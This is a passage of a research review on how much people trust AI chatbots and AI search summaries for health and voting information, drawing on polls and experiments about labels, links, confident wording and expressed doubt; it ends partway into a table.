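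People are more reluctant to let a chatbot help them decide how to vote. *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a report by the survey company Verasight, found that 63% of 1,000 adults surveyed in March 2026 said they weren't comfortable using one to help choose a candidate in the midterms. The other 37% were at least somewhat comfortable, though they didn't necessarily plan to do it. Of the full sample, 56% never used chatbots to learn about politics.

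The polling firm Change Research surveyed 1,892 registered voters online in May 2026, and 15% said they were very or somewhat likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 62% for Google Search. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (Caucus AI, 2026) notes that many people who choose Google may read AI summaries there. Change Research recruited people through targeted adverts and text messages rather than at random, so its figures are less certain than the sample size suggests.

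The same voters judged whether AI tools, including search summaries, or the candidates themselves gave more accurate information. Of these voters, 14% chose AI, 36% chose the candidates, 14% considered them equally accurate, and 36% said neither was accurate. This looks like a poor result for AI, since candidates have an interest in flattering themselves, though some voters may have meant only that candidates know their own positions best.

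None of these polls measured how far people would trust a chatbot for a registration deadline, a polling place or the identification they need to bring. A voter could trust a chatbot to look up a date but not to recommend a candidate. The low figures for politics therefore don't show that voters will doubt a chatbot's practical answers, where an error is most likely to keep them from voting.

### What has changed since 2024

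AP-NORC asked many of the same questions in the summer of 2024, when it surveyed 1,019 adults. Some of the answers are directly comparable.

| What people told AP-NORC | 2024 | 2026 | Same wording? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get information about the government from a chatbot daily | 6% | 11% | Yes |
| Trust chatbots a great deal or quite a bit on the government | 3% | 7% | Yes |
| Extremely or very confident that AI information is reliable and factual | 5% | 9% | Yes |
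| Chatbot results are always or often factual | 8% | 16% | Examples added in 2026 |
| Trust AI a great deal or quite a bit on the election outcome | 7% | 15% | No |

The apparent doubling of trust in the last row may partly reflect changes in the question. AP-NORC asked about "an artificial intelligence, or AI, chatbot" in 2024 and "AI-powered search results" in 2026, and the elections were different. AP-NORC also added the names ChatGPT and Claude to the question about whether chatbot results are factual, which may have reminded people of products they liked.

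In the three rows where the wording stayed the same, daily use and both measures of trust rose, although strong trust is still rare. The larger change was a fall in outright doubt. AP-NORC found that the share of adults with little or no confidence in AI information fell from 64% to 49%, and the share who were somewhat confident rose from 30% to 41%. Many people seem to have moved from rejecting AI information to accepting it with reservations.

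Quinnipiac University's national polling (2026) found much less change in trust over a shorter period. In March 2026, 21% of Americans thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, about the same as in April 2025. Over those 11 months, the share who had never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27%. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found a faster fall in the share of adults who never used AI for everyday personal purposes, from 51% in April 2025 to 38% in November.

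When many new people start using AI, trust among users can fall even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose that 30 of 100 adults use chatbots for health, and that 21 of these users and 13 of the 70 non-users trust the answers, roughly as in KFF's poll. Trust is then 70% among users and 19% among non-users. If ten sceptical non-users start using chatbots because their doctors are hard to reach, and stay sceptical, trust among users drops to 53% (21 of 40). Trust among non-users rises to 22% (13 of 60), and trust across all 100 adults stays at 34%. A poll that tracks only users could therefore show a large drop in trust when only the mix of users had changed.

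### Who trusts AI answers more

The 51-point gap KFF found between users and non-users is larger than any gap by age, race, income or party in these polls. Pew found that 45% of people who got health information from chatbots often or extremely often rated it highly accurate, compared with 13% of those who did so sometimes or rarely. The frequent users were about a sixth of all people who got health information from chatbots, but they gave about two-fifths of the "highly accurate" ratings.

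People who already trusted AI were probably more willing to try chatbots, and those who got bad answers may have stopped using them. That would produce a gap in trust between users and non-users even if using chatbots changed no one's opinion. Regular users may also have found the answers usually right, or just grown used to them. A poll taken at one time can't separate these explanations, so it can't show that using a chatbot makes people trust it. Kikuchi and colleagues found some evidence that attitudes affect use, or are at least associated with it. Among people more excited than concerned about AI, 60% had used chatbots for health, compared with 21% of those more concerned than excited.

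Age seems to affect whether people consult a chatbot about health more than whether they believe it. In Pew's June survey, 44% of adults under 30 had used chatbots for health, compared with 17% of those aged 65 and over. But in the October survey, older and younger users were about equally likely to rate the information as accurate. Users under 50 were more likely than older ones to find it easy to understand (47% against 31%) and highly personalised (30% against 10%).

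The election polls are broadly consistent with this. Caucus AI reported that 21% of voters under 35 were likely to ask a chatbot about candidates, compared with 8% of those over 65. Voters under 35 were only slightly more likely than voters overall to rate AI at least as highly as the candidates on accuracy (31% compared with 28%). Verasight found a wider age gap, with 48% of people aged 30 to 49 comfortable using a chatbot to choose a candidate, compared with 22% of those aged 65 and over.

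Use also varies with race and education. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 56% of Asian adults had used chatbots for health, compared with 39% of Hispanic, 35% of Black and 29% of White adults, although the Asian adults surveyed all spoke English. Among college graduates, 44% had done so, compared with 23% of people with no more than a high school education. In the Change Research poll, 37% of voters of colour and nearly half of Black voters considered AI at least as accurate as political candidates.

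Party makes little difference to whether people are comfortable using a chatbot to help choose a candidate. Verasight found that 59% of Republicans, 63% of Democrats and 67% of independents were uncomfortable, and these gaps are small for a poll of 1,000 people. Independents were also the most sceptical group in the Change Research poll, where 56% of them said neither AI nor the candidates provided accurate information. Their doubts about AI may be part of a wider distrust of political information.

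The evidence is mixed on whether people with less access to medical care use chatbots more for health. In Pew's October survey, 11% of uninsured adults often used chatbots for health information, compared with 7% of insured adults, Healthcare Dive reported. Pew found that uninsured people were more likely to use chatbots for health even after accounting for age, income and other factors. KFF found that 30% of uninsured adults had used AI for mental health, compared with 14% of insured adults, but it found no difference for physical health.

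NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps*, a follow-up to its October 2025 survey, describes slightly higher trust among people without regular access to care. One possible reason is that these people think less of doctors and health websites, so they can see chatbots as equally good without having a high opinion of them. In Pew's survey, 47% of uninsured people who got information from health care providers rated it as highly accurate, compared with 67% of insured people. For major health websites, the figures were 31% and 50%.

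### Why use grows while strong trust stays rare

People have many reasons for using AI that don't require much trust. In a KFF survey, 65% of people who had used AI for health said a major reason was wanting quick or immediate information or support. For 41%, it was wanting to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider, and for 36%, it was feeling more comfortable looking up health topics privately. Only 18% said a major reason was that they thought the information was as reliable as what a provider would tell them. Another 47% called this a minor reason, so reliability matters to most users but isn't usually a major reason for using AI.

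Cost and access matter a great deal to some groups. Among users under 30, 38% said a major reason for using AI was that they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment, compared with 6% of users aged 50 and over. Among users with household incomes below $40,000, 32% said they couldn't afford to see a provider. West Health found that 27% of people who had used AI in the past 30 days did so because they didn't want to pay for a doctor's visit, and 14% because they couldn't. People in this position may be choosing between a chatbot and no advice at all, so it can be sensible for them to use a source they consider only fairly accurate.

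People also keep using AI when they have worries about it. KFF found that 41% of AI health users had uploaded personal medical information, such as test results or a doctor's notes. Of those, 65% were concerned about its privacy but had evidently decided that getting an explanation was worth the risk. They may make the same judgment when they doubt an answer's accuracy.

Heavy use of sources that people don't trust is also not new. AP-NORC found that 42% of adults got information about the government from social media every day, although only 12% trusted it a great deal or quite a bit on that subject. Public television and radio were trusted most, at 27%, but only 19% used them daily. People often get information from whatever is convenient or already in front of them. AI search summaries take this further, because people who distrust AI still see them when they search for something else.

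Many people seem to value AI more for explaining things than for establishing facts. In AP-NORC's poll, 46% of adults expected AI to make complicated information or problems easier to understand, and 22% expected it to make this harder. But more adults expected AI to make it harder (34%) than easier (22%) to know which information about the government is true. A patient who already has her lab results, for example, may want a chatbot to explain the terms in them but not to give a diagnosis.

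Users may also believe they can spot the mistakes themselves. In KFF's May poll, 56% of adults were confident they could tell whether health information from AI tools or chatbots was true or false. The figure was 69% among people who used AI for health at least monthly and 51% among those who used it only occasionally or never. If they are right, they can use a source they only half trust with little harm, because they will reject its errors.

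This confidence may be misplaced. Only 20% of adults told AP-NORC that it was easy to verify the accuracy of AI-generated information, and 42% said it was difficult. Half the people in Pew's October survey found it at least somewhat difficult to judge the accuracy of health information from any source. In the *When Should I Trust This?* experiment, people rated correct chatbot answers as barely more accurate than wrong ones. People who say they don't fully trust chatbots but rely on their own judgement to catch errors may therefore accept nearly as many wrong answers as people who trust chatbots completely.

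## Experiments comparing trust in chatbots and in search engines

Experiments have found no consistent difference between trust in AI answers and trust in search results. When Li and Aral showed people identical text labeled as either an AI answer or a search result, the AI label lowered trust slightly, if at all. In a small laboratory study, people who used both tools for health questions trusted ChatGPT more than Google. A larger survey of people who use both found no difference. These results conflict less than they seem to, because moving from a search engine to a chatbot changes the wording, the format and the way people interact with the tool, as well as the label.

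### Identical text under two labels

Li and Aral measured the label effect, the change in trust caused only by telling people that AI wrote a text. In January 2024, they entered nine questions into Google and saved the AI summaries. Five questions were about policy debates, such as whether more gun control leads to more or less crime and whether universal healthcare would be good for Americans' health. The other four were about government policy to fight inflation, jobs replaced by AI, how often adults need vaccines, and the harmful effects of climate change. None was a practical question about how to vote.

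In March and April 2024, 4,927 US adults each rated answers to all nine questions. One group of 814 saw the summaries without their links and learned that AI had written them. Another group of 842 saw the same words laid out as a featured snippet, and Li and Aral told them that AI had not created the text. Both groups read a single ready-made answer, so the experiment doesn't compare AI with a list of links that people must choose from and read.

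The search group rated the answers an average of 0.043 points higher on the 7-point trust scale, the same gap as if one person in 23 had rated them a full point higher and everyone else had rated them the same. Participants also rated how willing they would be to share each answer with a friend, and the search group's ratings were 0.141 points higher.

Both gaps were statistically significant in the main analysis, but that analysis treated all 44,343 sets of ratings as independent. Each person supplied nine sets, and someone who rates one answer generously will probably rate the next generously too. Li and Aral therefore ran a check called randomization inference, in which they reshuffled the group assignments 500 times and counted how often chance alone produced a gap as large as the real one. This happened 27% of the time for trust and 2% of the time for sharing.

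The AI label made people less willing to share an answer, but the experiment doesn't clearly show that it made them trust the answer less. A rough calculation from the 27% figure puts the true gap in trust between about −0.03 and 0.12 points. Even the top of that range is small, so the experiment is good evidence against the label having a large effect on trust.

The AI label significantly lowered trust only on the topic of inflation. For vaccine schedules and climate change, it significantly lowered willingness to share, but not trust. The inflation answer contained a serious mistake, because it included higher government spending and lower tax rates, which are remedies for deflation. The vaccine answer also contained a mistake, about the ages at which adults need a booster, but the label had no significant effect on trust in that answer. The label may have made people read the inflation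 answer more critically, but two flawed answers are too few to show whether an AI label helps people notice errors.

### Links, highlights, ratings and explanations

Li and Aral gave four more groups the AI summaries, adding one feature for each group. The table compares these groups, and the search group, with people who saw the plain AI summaries. The percentages in brackets show how often a gap at least that large appeared when Li and Aral randomly reshuffled people among the groups.

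| Difference from the plain AI summary | Trust (points out of 7) | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Search label and layout | +0.043 (27%) | +0.141 (2%) |
| Reference links | +0.091 (3%) | +0.121 (4%) |
| Uncertainty highlighting | −0.157 (under 1%) | −0.179 (under 1%) |
| Other users' ratings, good and bad combined | +0.018 (64%) | +0.022 (68%) |
| Explanation of how the system works | −0.011 (77%) | +0.011 (85%) |

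Reference links raised trust by about twice as much as the search label did. The group with links saw the summaries as Google had originally presented them, and their ratings were about 0.05 points higher than the search group's. No test of that difference is reported, and it is small enough to be chance. But it suggests that AI text was at a slight disadvantage only because Li and Aral had removed its links.

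The links raised trust even when one of them was bad. In some answers, Li and Aral replaced one link with a broken link or a link to an irrelevant page. These answers scored 0.021 points lower than answers with valid links, but the difference wasn't significant. People spent longest on the first answer they saw, yet those whose first answer had a bad link didn't trust it less. Each altered answer had only one bad link, and a reader who tried another might have found a page that worked, so the experiment doesn't show how people would react if every reference were false.

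In the highlighting group, green marked passages for which Google had supposedly found similar content elsewhere, and orange marked passages for which it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. Some answers had both colours and others had only orange. Li and Aral conclude that highlighting lowered trust even when it also showed people which passages were well supported.

Their own figures give little support to that conclusion. Answers with only orange highlighting scored 0.338 points lower than those with both colours. If participants saw the two versions about equally often, the average drop of 0.157 points reflects a drop of about 0.33 for orange alone and almost none for both colours. The green passages seem to have offset the orange ones. The lower trust in answers with only orange may also have been reasonable, since Li and Aral used orange for claims on which they had found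 conflicting evidence.

Li and Aral made up the ratings from other users, so the ratings had no connection with the accuracy of the answers. They told participants either that 65–95% of users had found AI information on the topic helpful or that only 5–35% had. Trust was 0.213 points lower with the low ratings than with the high ones, about five times the gap between the AI and search labels. The combined effect in the table is close to zero because the effects of the high and low ratings largely cancelled out.

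The explanation came from Google's own account of its AI search, which described how the company tries to reduce errors and listed some remaining limitations, such as misrepresented facts and bias. It had no effect on average, but it raised trust and willingness to share among people who had never used generative AI, who may have found it mostly reassuring.

### Who responded most, and what the clicks mean

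People with a college degree, people who had worked in technology and frequent users of AI trusted the AI-labelled answers more than others. Republicans trusted them more than Democrats or people with neutral politics. Reference links had a larger effect on people without a degree, people outside the technology industry and Democrats. Li and Aral found no clear pattern by age, gender or ethnicity, except that bad ratings seemed to affect younger people more.

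These subgroup results are less certain than the main ones because the groups are smaller and Li and Aral made many comparisons. They also couldn't randomly assign people's degrees, political parties or AI habits, so these comparisons, like those in polls, don't show what causes the differences in trust.

Li and Aral also recorded clicks and time. For each extra point of trust in an AI answer, participants made 0.107 more clicks and spent 1.1 seconds less on a page that took them roughly 50 seconds. Li and Aral suggest that people who trust AI examine its answers less critically. But trust accounted for only about 0.1% of the variation in either measure, and the clicks included those made to fill in the ratings. Most of these participants had no reference links to click. The figures are therefore very weak evidence about whether people who trust an AI answer check its sources.

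The group with reference links spent 5.9 seconds longer per answer and made 0.33 more clicks than the group without them, so some people probably opened the links. Most people would have a stronger reason to look at other websites when searching for themselves. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports a field experiment on people's own searches. According to PPC Land, AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 39.8% among the 1,065 Chrome users in the experiment. People may have clicked less because they trusted the summary or because it was enough for their purposes.

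### Trust after using the real tools

In *Trusting the Search*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2024) asked 21 people to look up health questions on computers in a university laboratory. Each person used Google for three questions and ChatGPT for three others. Half started with Google and half with ChatGPT. The questions, such as "How can I lower my heart rate?", came from a Yahoo forum and covered general facts, treatments and symptoms. People could rephrase their questions and ask follow-ups until they were satisfied.

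After each question, participants rated the information by scoring 11 statements from 1 to 5. ChatGPT averaged 4.05 and Google 3.77, a statistically significant difference that was similar for all three kinds of question. Participants also trusted ChatGPT itself more than Google (3.58 compared with 3.31), but they were about equally willing to use either tool for health purposes in future (3.52 for ChatGPT and 3.57 for Google).

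In interviews afterwards, participants said ChatGPT understood their questions and gave direct, well-organised answers. Ten complained about commercial material on Google. But one participant had checked article references from ChatGPT and found them all wrong, and another distrusted its answers when they sounded too certain.

These interviews help explain the ratings, but Sun and colleagues didn't grade the answers for accuracy, so it's unclear whether people trusted ChatGPT more because its answers were better or only because they were clearer. *Can You Tell Me?* (2026), a study of AI assistants for search, cites earlier work by Mayerhofer and colleagues in which people often misplaced their trust in a chat tool because the tool was easy to use and its answers seemed perfect.

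Mendel (2025), in *Laypeople's Use of and Attitudes Toward Large Language Models and Search Engines*, found no such lead for chatbots in a February 2024 survey of 281 Americans who used both tools for health. Participants rated their trust in each tool from memory on a 7-point scale, and the ratings did not differ significantly. With that many people rating both tools, the survey would very probably have detected a gap as large, relative to the spread of ratings, as the laboratory study found for trust in the tools.

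Other ratings did differ. Participants considered search engines more useful but thought chatbots were less biased and did less to benefit advertisers. Chatbots' answers also provoked fewer negative feelings. Mendel suggests that these opinions offset one another, since people may trust a source because it seems competent or because it seems to have no reason to mislead them. This explanation is plausible and fits the complaints about commercial material in the laboratory study, but the survey didn't test it.

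For *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews*, Wardle, Urbani and Wang (2025) watched 27 people search for health information in the summer and autumn of 2024. Each person asked whether the herb St John's wort is effective for depression, then researched a concern of their own, such as bruising easily or a torn knee cartilage. They thought aloud as they used Google, ChatGPT and Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. The researchers analysed these comments but did not calculate trust scores.

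Of the 27 participants, 23 liked something about ChatGPT's format or speed, including some who doubted its answers. About two-thirds were concerned that it didn't cite sources. Wardle and colleagues found that 15 used information from AI tools to guide further searches, even though many were sceptical about trusting it.

Participants were cautious about Google's AI summaries. Five skipped them, and nobody ended a search with one. One person scrolled past on seeing the words "AI overview", remembering that Google's AI had once recommended eating rocks. This person rejected the answer because of its label, before judging it, which is a label effect outside a controlled experiment. Alexa did worst. Seventeen participants wouldn't normally use it for such questions, and 11 thought its sources were poor.

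The order of the searches may have raised participants' trust in ChatGPT. Everyone used Google first, then ChatGPT, then Alexa, and about half the participants mentioned trusting information because it matched something they had already seen or heard. When they used ChatGPT, they had just read about the same subject on Google, so they had a comparison that someone who starts with ChatGPT lacks.

Comparisons of real tools don't always favour the chatbot, either. *Assessing the Capability of Large Language Models for Navigation* used scenarios about finding care in the Australian health system, and participants were more willing to adopt Google than Microsoft's chatbot Copilot. They had five minutes and one attempt at each task, which left little room for the back-and-forth that participants in the laboratory study liked. The comparison also measured willingness to adopt a tool, which is not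 the same as trust in its answers.

### Separating the label from the writing

One explanation for the mixed results is that an AI label lowers trust while AI writing raises it. In experiments that use identical text, only the label can affect trust, but in those that use real tools, the writing, format and conversation can too. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested part of this explanation by varying the label and the true author separately.

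They took answers to 75 health questions from a collection written by health professionals, and had GPT-4 write answers of similar length. Each of the 142 participants read six answers, all by the same kind of author. Three had a label that attributed them to human professionals and three had one that attributed them to AI. Participants didn't know that a label could be false. Their average trust scores, out of 5, were:

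| | Labelled as a professional's | Labelled as AI's |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a professional | 4.01 | 3.76 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 4.07 | 3.87 |

The AI label lowered trust by about 0.22 points overall, and GPT-4's writing raised it by about 0.08. The explanation predicts these opposite effects. The effect of the writing is less certain because different people read the two kinds of text, and 0.08 is a small difference between groups of about 70.

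However, the label and writing together can't explain why people in the laboratory trusted ChatGPT more than Google. In the 2025 experiment, correctly labelled AI answers scored 0.14 points lower than correctly labelled answers from professionals. In the laboratory, ChatGPT scored 0.28 points higher than Google. If the two studies are comparable, something else must have favoured ChatGPT by around 0.4 points. They had different participants, though, and used slightly different questionnaires.

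The most likely reason is that people in the laboratory were comparing ChatGPT with web pages rather than with a professional's tidy answer. They had to find, open and read those pages, some of which had advertising. They could also ask ChatGPT to clarify. No single experiment has yet separated these influences, so their relative importance is unknown. Studies of wording and length can test some of them by changing one feature of an answer at a time.

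### The label effect depends on the alternative

The AI label lowered trust by about 5.5% of the scale's range in the 2025 experiment by Sun and colleagues, but by only 0.7% in Li and Aral's. A likely reason is that Sun and colleagues compared it with a "human professional" label, which implies medical training, while Li and Aral compared it with search snippets that had no AI label and no information about who wrote them. Evidence that people prefer doctors or nurses to AI therefore doesn't show that they prefer search results to AI.

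In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) found the same preference for professionals in a larger sample. In a July 2025 experiment, 1,502 US adults read health advice that they were led to believe came from a human nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. They rated the human nurse's advice as more credible than advice from either AI source.

The content of the advice affected its credibility about as much as its source did, and sometimes more. Some people read accurate advice that fitted common expectations, such as going to the emergency room for chest discomfort. Others read accurate but surprising advice, such as treating acid reflux when a heart attack was unlikely, and found it less credible, especially when the risk was high. People who judge answers this way will tend to put too much trust in wrong answers they expect and too little in correct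 answers that surprise them.

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), 100 people judged medical answers with random labels. The labels had little effect overall, but a "Doctor" label made accurate AI answers seem more trustworthy than an "AI" label did. It had no significant effect on trust in inaccurate AI answers. The "Doctor" label therefore helped people separate good answers from bad ones, although this effect came from only one of several comparisons.

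Experiments may also exaggerate how much labels matter in ordinary life. Landrum and colleagues excluded participants who couldn't correctly identify the source of the advice, so everyone left in their sample had noticed the label, but many readers of AI search summaries may not notice one.

### True and false answers in different formats

Most of these experiments measure only whether people trust AI more or less. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, also tested whether people could tell true information from false. Their study is the closest recent follow-up to Li and Aral's, though it compares ChatGPT with an online article and a forum post rather than with search results.

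In one experiment, 405 Polish adults read four short health texts. Two were true, including one saying that vitamin C doesn't prevent infections, and two were false, including one claiming that 80% of people with high blood pressure don't need medication. Each person saw all four in the same format, as images of an article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post, and rated their credibility from 1 to 5.

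| Format | True texts | False texts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 0.99 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.53 |
| Forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.37 |

Average credibility did not differ significantly between the article and the ChatGPT conversation. But people found the false texts more credible when they came from ChatGPT, and found the true texts about equally credible in both formats. They were therefore considerably worse at telling true texts from false ones with ChatGPT.

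Frequent chatbot users were no better at resisting the false texts. The problem was not specific to AI, since people did even worse with the forum post. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero suggest that conversational formats make people read less critically, but the formats they compared also differed in other ways. The article had a photograph and sharing buttons, and the forum post had a username that suggested medical expertise.

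The experiment used only two false texts, so the result could also depend on something peculiar to those claims. The participants were mostly students, 80% were women, and they saw pictures instead of using the tools. Still, the experiment gives some reason to doubt that an AI label simply makes people more cautious. If the result holds for other claims, people could trust a chatbot and a website equally on average and still believe more false information from the chatbot.

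### Who took part and which tools they used

The evidence that people trust ChatGPT more than Google depends heavily on one group of 21 people. A university recruited them on campus, and 16 were women and 15 were aged 18 to 24. All of them already used search engines, and 15 used conversational tools. Older people who have never tried a chatbot might react quite differently, especially since people who don't use AI trust it much less in polls than those who do.

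Mendel's sample was larger but left out people who don't use chatbots for health. In the initial survey of 2,002 people, 96% had used search engines for health and 32% had used chatbots. People who gave up on chatbots because they distrusted them are less likely to appear in the final comparison, so the study's finding of equal trust probably makes chatbots look better than they would in a survey of all adults. The finding could still be right for regular users of both tools.

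Wardle and colleagues recruited people through acquaintances, and 74% had at least an undergraduate degree. Their interviews are better evidence of why people trust or doubt an answer than of how common those reasons are. Li and Aral had the broadest sample, which they recruited to match the US population by age, gender and ethnicity. But only 9% of their participants were 65 or older, compared with 22% of US adults, and 58% leaned Democratic and 24% Republican.

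The tools have also changed since these studies. The laboratory participants used a July 2023 version of GPT-4 that couldn't search the web, and most people in Wardle and colleagues' interviews used the older ChatGPT 3.5. Li and Aral's summaries came from a trial version of Google's AI search. ChatGPT can now search the web and link to its sources, which removes one of the main objections from the interviews. Li and Aral's results suggest that the links will raise trust even when readers don't check them.

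Google has changed at least as much. In a new experiment, someone assigned to use Google for health questions would now often read an AI answer before seeing any links. To repeat the 2024 comparison today, researchers would have to hide the AI answers from some participants. Otherwise they would mostly be comparing trust in one AI answer with trust in another.

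## What in an answer raises or lowers trust

A cue is any feature that people use to judge an answer. Researchers can test a cue by changing it and keeping the rest of the answer the same. A cue helps people only if it appears more often in right answers than in wrong ones, or if it leads them to information that shows whether the answer is right. Several of the cues that affect trust most don't meet either condition.

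### Length and confident wording

A language model gives each possible next word a probability as it writes. If it puts 95% on option B of a multiple-choice question, it is more likely to be right than if it puts 40% there. Readers never see these numbers, and Steyvers and colleagues tested how much of the model's confidence readers can infer from its writing.

Steyvers and colleagues had 301 people read language models' answers and explanations and estimate the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low internal confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% right.

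The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78 at separating right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance, while people who read the ordinary explanations scored about 0.6. On the multiple-choice questions, people also greatly overestimated how many answers were right, probably partly because the selected questions were unusually hard.

The researchers then had the models write nine versions of their answers, combining three levels of stated confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") with a long explanation, a short one or none. Long explanations typically ran 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination between the two was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

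People also trusted answers more when they were worded confidently. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% of those that began "I'm completely sure it's". The figure was 68% for "I would answer it's", so people relied more on answers that stated no level of confidence than on those that began "I'm pretty sure it's".

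Confident wording would be a good cue if models used it only when they were likely to be right. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the ratings of answers whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. Both calibration and discrimination improved. People's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because most participants didn't know the subjects and would have needed another source to correct an answer they rightly doubted. When they rejected the model's answer, they chose the right one 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

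*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) tested commercially available models and found that their confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. The models were more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones, so confident wording is likely to mislead people most on difficult questions.

Tone may matter less in ordinary medical advice than in one-line trivia answers. *But it sounded confident* tested AI-written advice about symptoms in confident and tentative tones, and participants tended to find the chatbot confident in both. Accuracy affected their trust most, and they often, though not always, recognised inaccurate advice. Perhaps readers notice "I'm not sure" at the start of an answer but miss milder hedges spread through a paragraph.

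### Expressed doubt

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that a quick search wouldn't settle. One group had no AI help. The other three read answers from Microsoft's Copilot, half of them wrong, and could follow the links or search for themselves. One of these three groups saw every answer stated plainly. For the other two, half the answers began by expressing doubt, in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") and impersonally for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems like").

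| What people saw | Final answer matched the AI's | Final answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| Plain AI answers | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person doubt in half the answers | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal doubt in half the answers | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person doubt significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy compared with plain answers. Impersonal doubt had smaller, nonsignificant effects. The two wordings did not differ significantly from each other on either measure, so the experiment doesn't establish that the first person works better.

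People were less willing to use the system when it expressed doubt in the first person. Their willingness averaged 2.91 on a 5-point scale, compared with 3.25 when it expressed no doubt and 3.36 when it expressed doubt impersonally. One reason may be that readers more often attributed first-person doubt to the system's own limitations (20.7%, compared with 7.4% for impersonal doubt). Readers of impersonal doubt more often attributed it to a hard question or conflicting information.

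When an AI expressed doubt in the first person in some of its answers, people accepted fewer wrong answers and still accepted most right ones. People who saw only plain answers accepted 67% of the wrong ones. Those who saw some first-person doubt accepted 56% of the wrong answers that the AI stated plainly and 48% of those that began with doubt. They accepted 92% of the right answers stated plainly and 89% of those that began with doubt. But people with no AI help reached the same wrong conclusions only 35% of the time, so even the doubtful answers misled some people.

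Kim and colleagues added expressions of doubt at random, so the doubt gave no information about which answers were wrong. It probably helped by prompting people to look elsewhere. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23% of those that didn't. Expressing doubt can improve decisions even when it is unrelated to accuracy, as long as people respond by checking and can find something more reliable.

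Showing the model's uncertainty has been less successful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 university-educated people eight similar medical questions, again with half the AI's answers wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. A second saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, and a third saw red shading on the words with the highest uncertainty. A fourth saw no uncertainty information.

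Shading words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. Acceptance rose by about six percentage points whether the answer was right or wrong. Readers may have taken the unshaded words as confirmed, much as green highlighting seems to have reassured people in Li and Aral's experiment. The shading is also an imperfect guide to accuracy because it reflects uncertainty about words, and a model can have low confidence in a choice between two synonyms but high confidence in a false claim.

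The diagram discouraged people from checking the answers. Those who saw it clicked links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for people shown no uncertainty information, and did fewer web searches. None of the three displays made people's final answers more accurate.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested explanations and sources separately. They gave 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictional chatbot called Theta answered each question, correctly half the time. Its answer came alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links, or with both.

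| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When answers came without explanations or sources, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Sources raised acceptance of right answers but lowered acceptance of wrong ones.

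The links were real and relevant, and mostly led to accurate information. People opened at least one in about a quarter of the cases when they could. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked ended with the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. People who click may be more careful generally, so the links may not account for the whole difference, but 45 participants wrote that they had rejected an answer because it conflicted with its sources.

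Sources could easily help readers less outside the experiment. Participants also wrote that links alone made an answer more credible, and in Li and Aral's experiment links raised trust even when one of them was bad. A chatbot with poor references may therefore gain trust without giving readers any way to detect its mistakes.

Three of the 12 explanations for Theta's wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts the share at roughly half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. None of the explanations for right answers contradicted themselves, so a contradiction always meant a wrong answer in this sample, but there were only three such explanations.

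Whether explanations leave people better informed depends on how often the chatbot is right. Theta was right 50% of the time, and people's final answers were right 47.7% of the time with explanations alone and 52.6% with sources alone. If the chatbot were right 90% of the time and people reacted in the same way, their answers would be right 72% of the time with explanations alone, 69% with sources alone and 74% with both. Explanations that lead people to accept more of a chatbot's wrong answers can still help overall if those errors are rare and the explanations also persuade people to accept many more right answers. People might react differently to a chatbot they knew was usually right.

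### Resemblance to a doctor

Medical answers from a chatbot can read much like a doctor's. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, researchers took 150 patient questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public, and had GPT-3, a 2020 model, answer them too. Four physicians rated 56% of the AI answers as high in accuracy and 44% as low. In one experiment, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer, and they were right about half the time.

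Another 96 people rated answers from all three groups without knowing who had written them.

| Answers | Judged valid | Trustworthy (out of 5) | Would follow the advice (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
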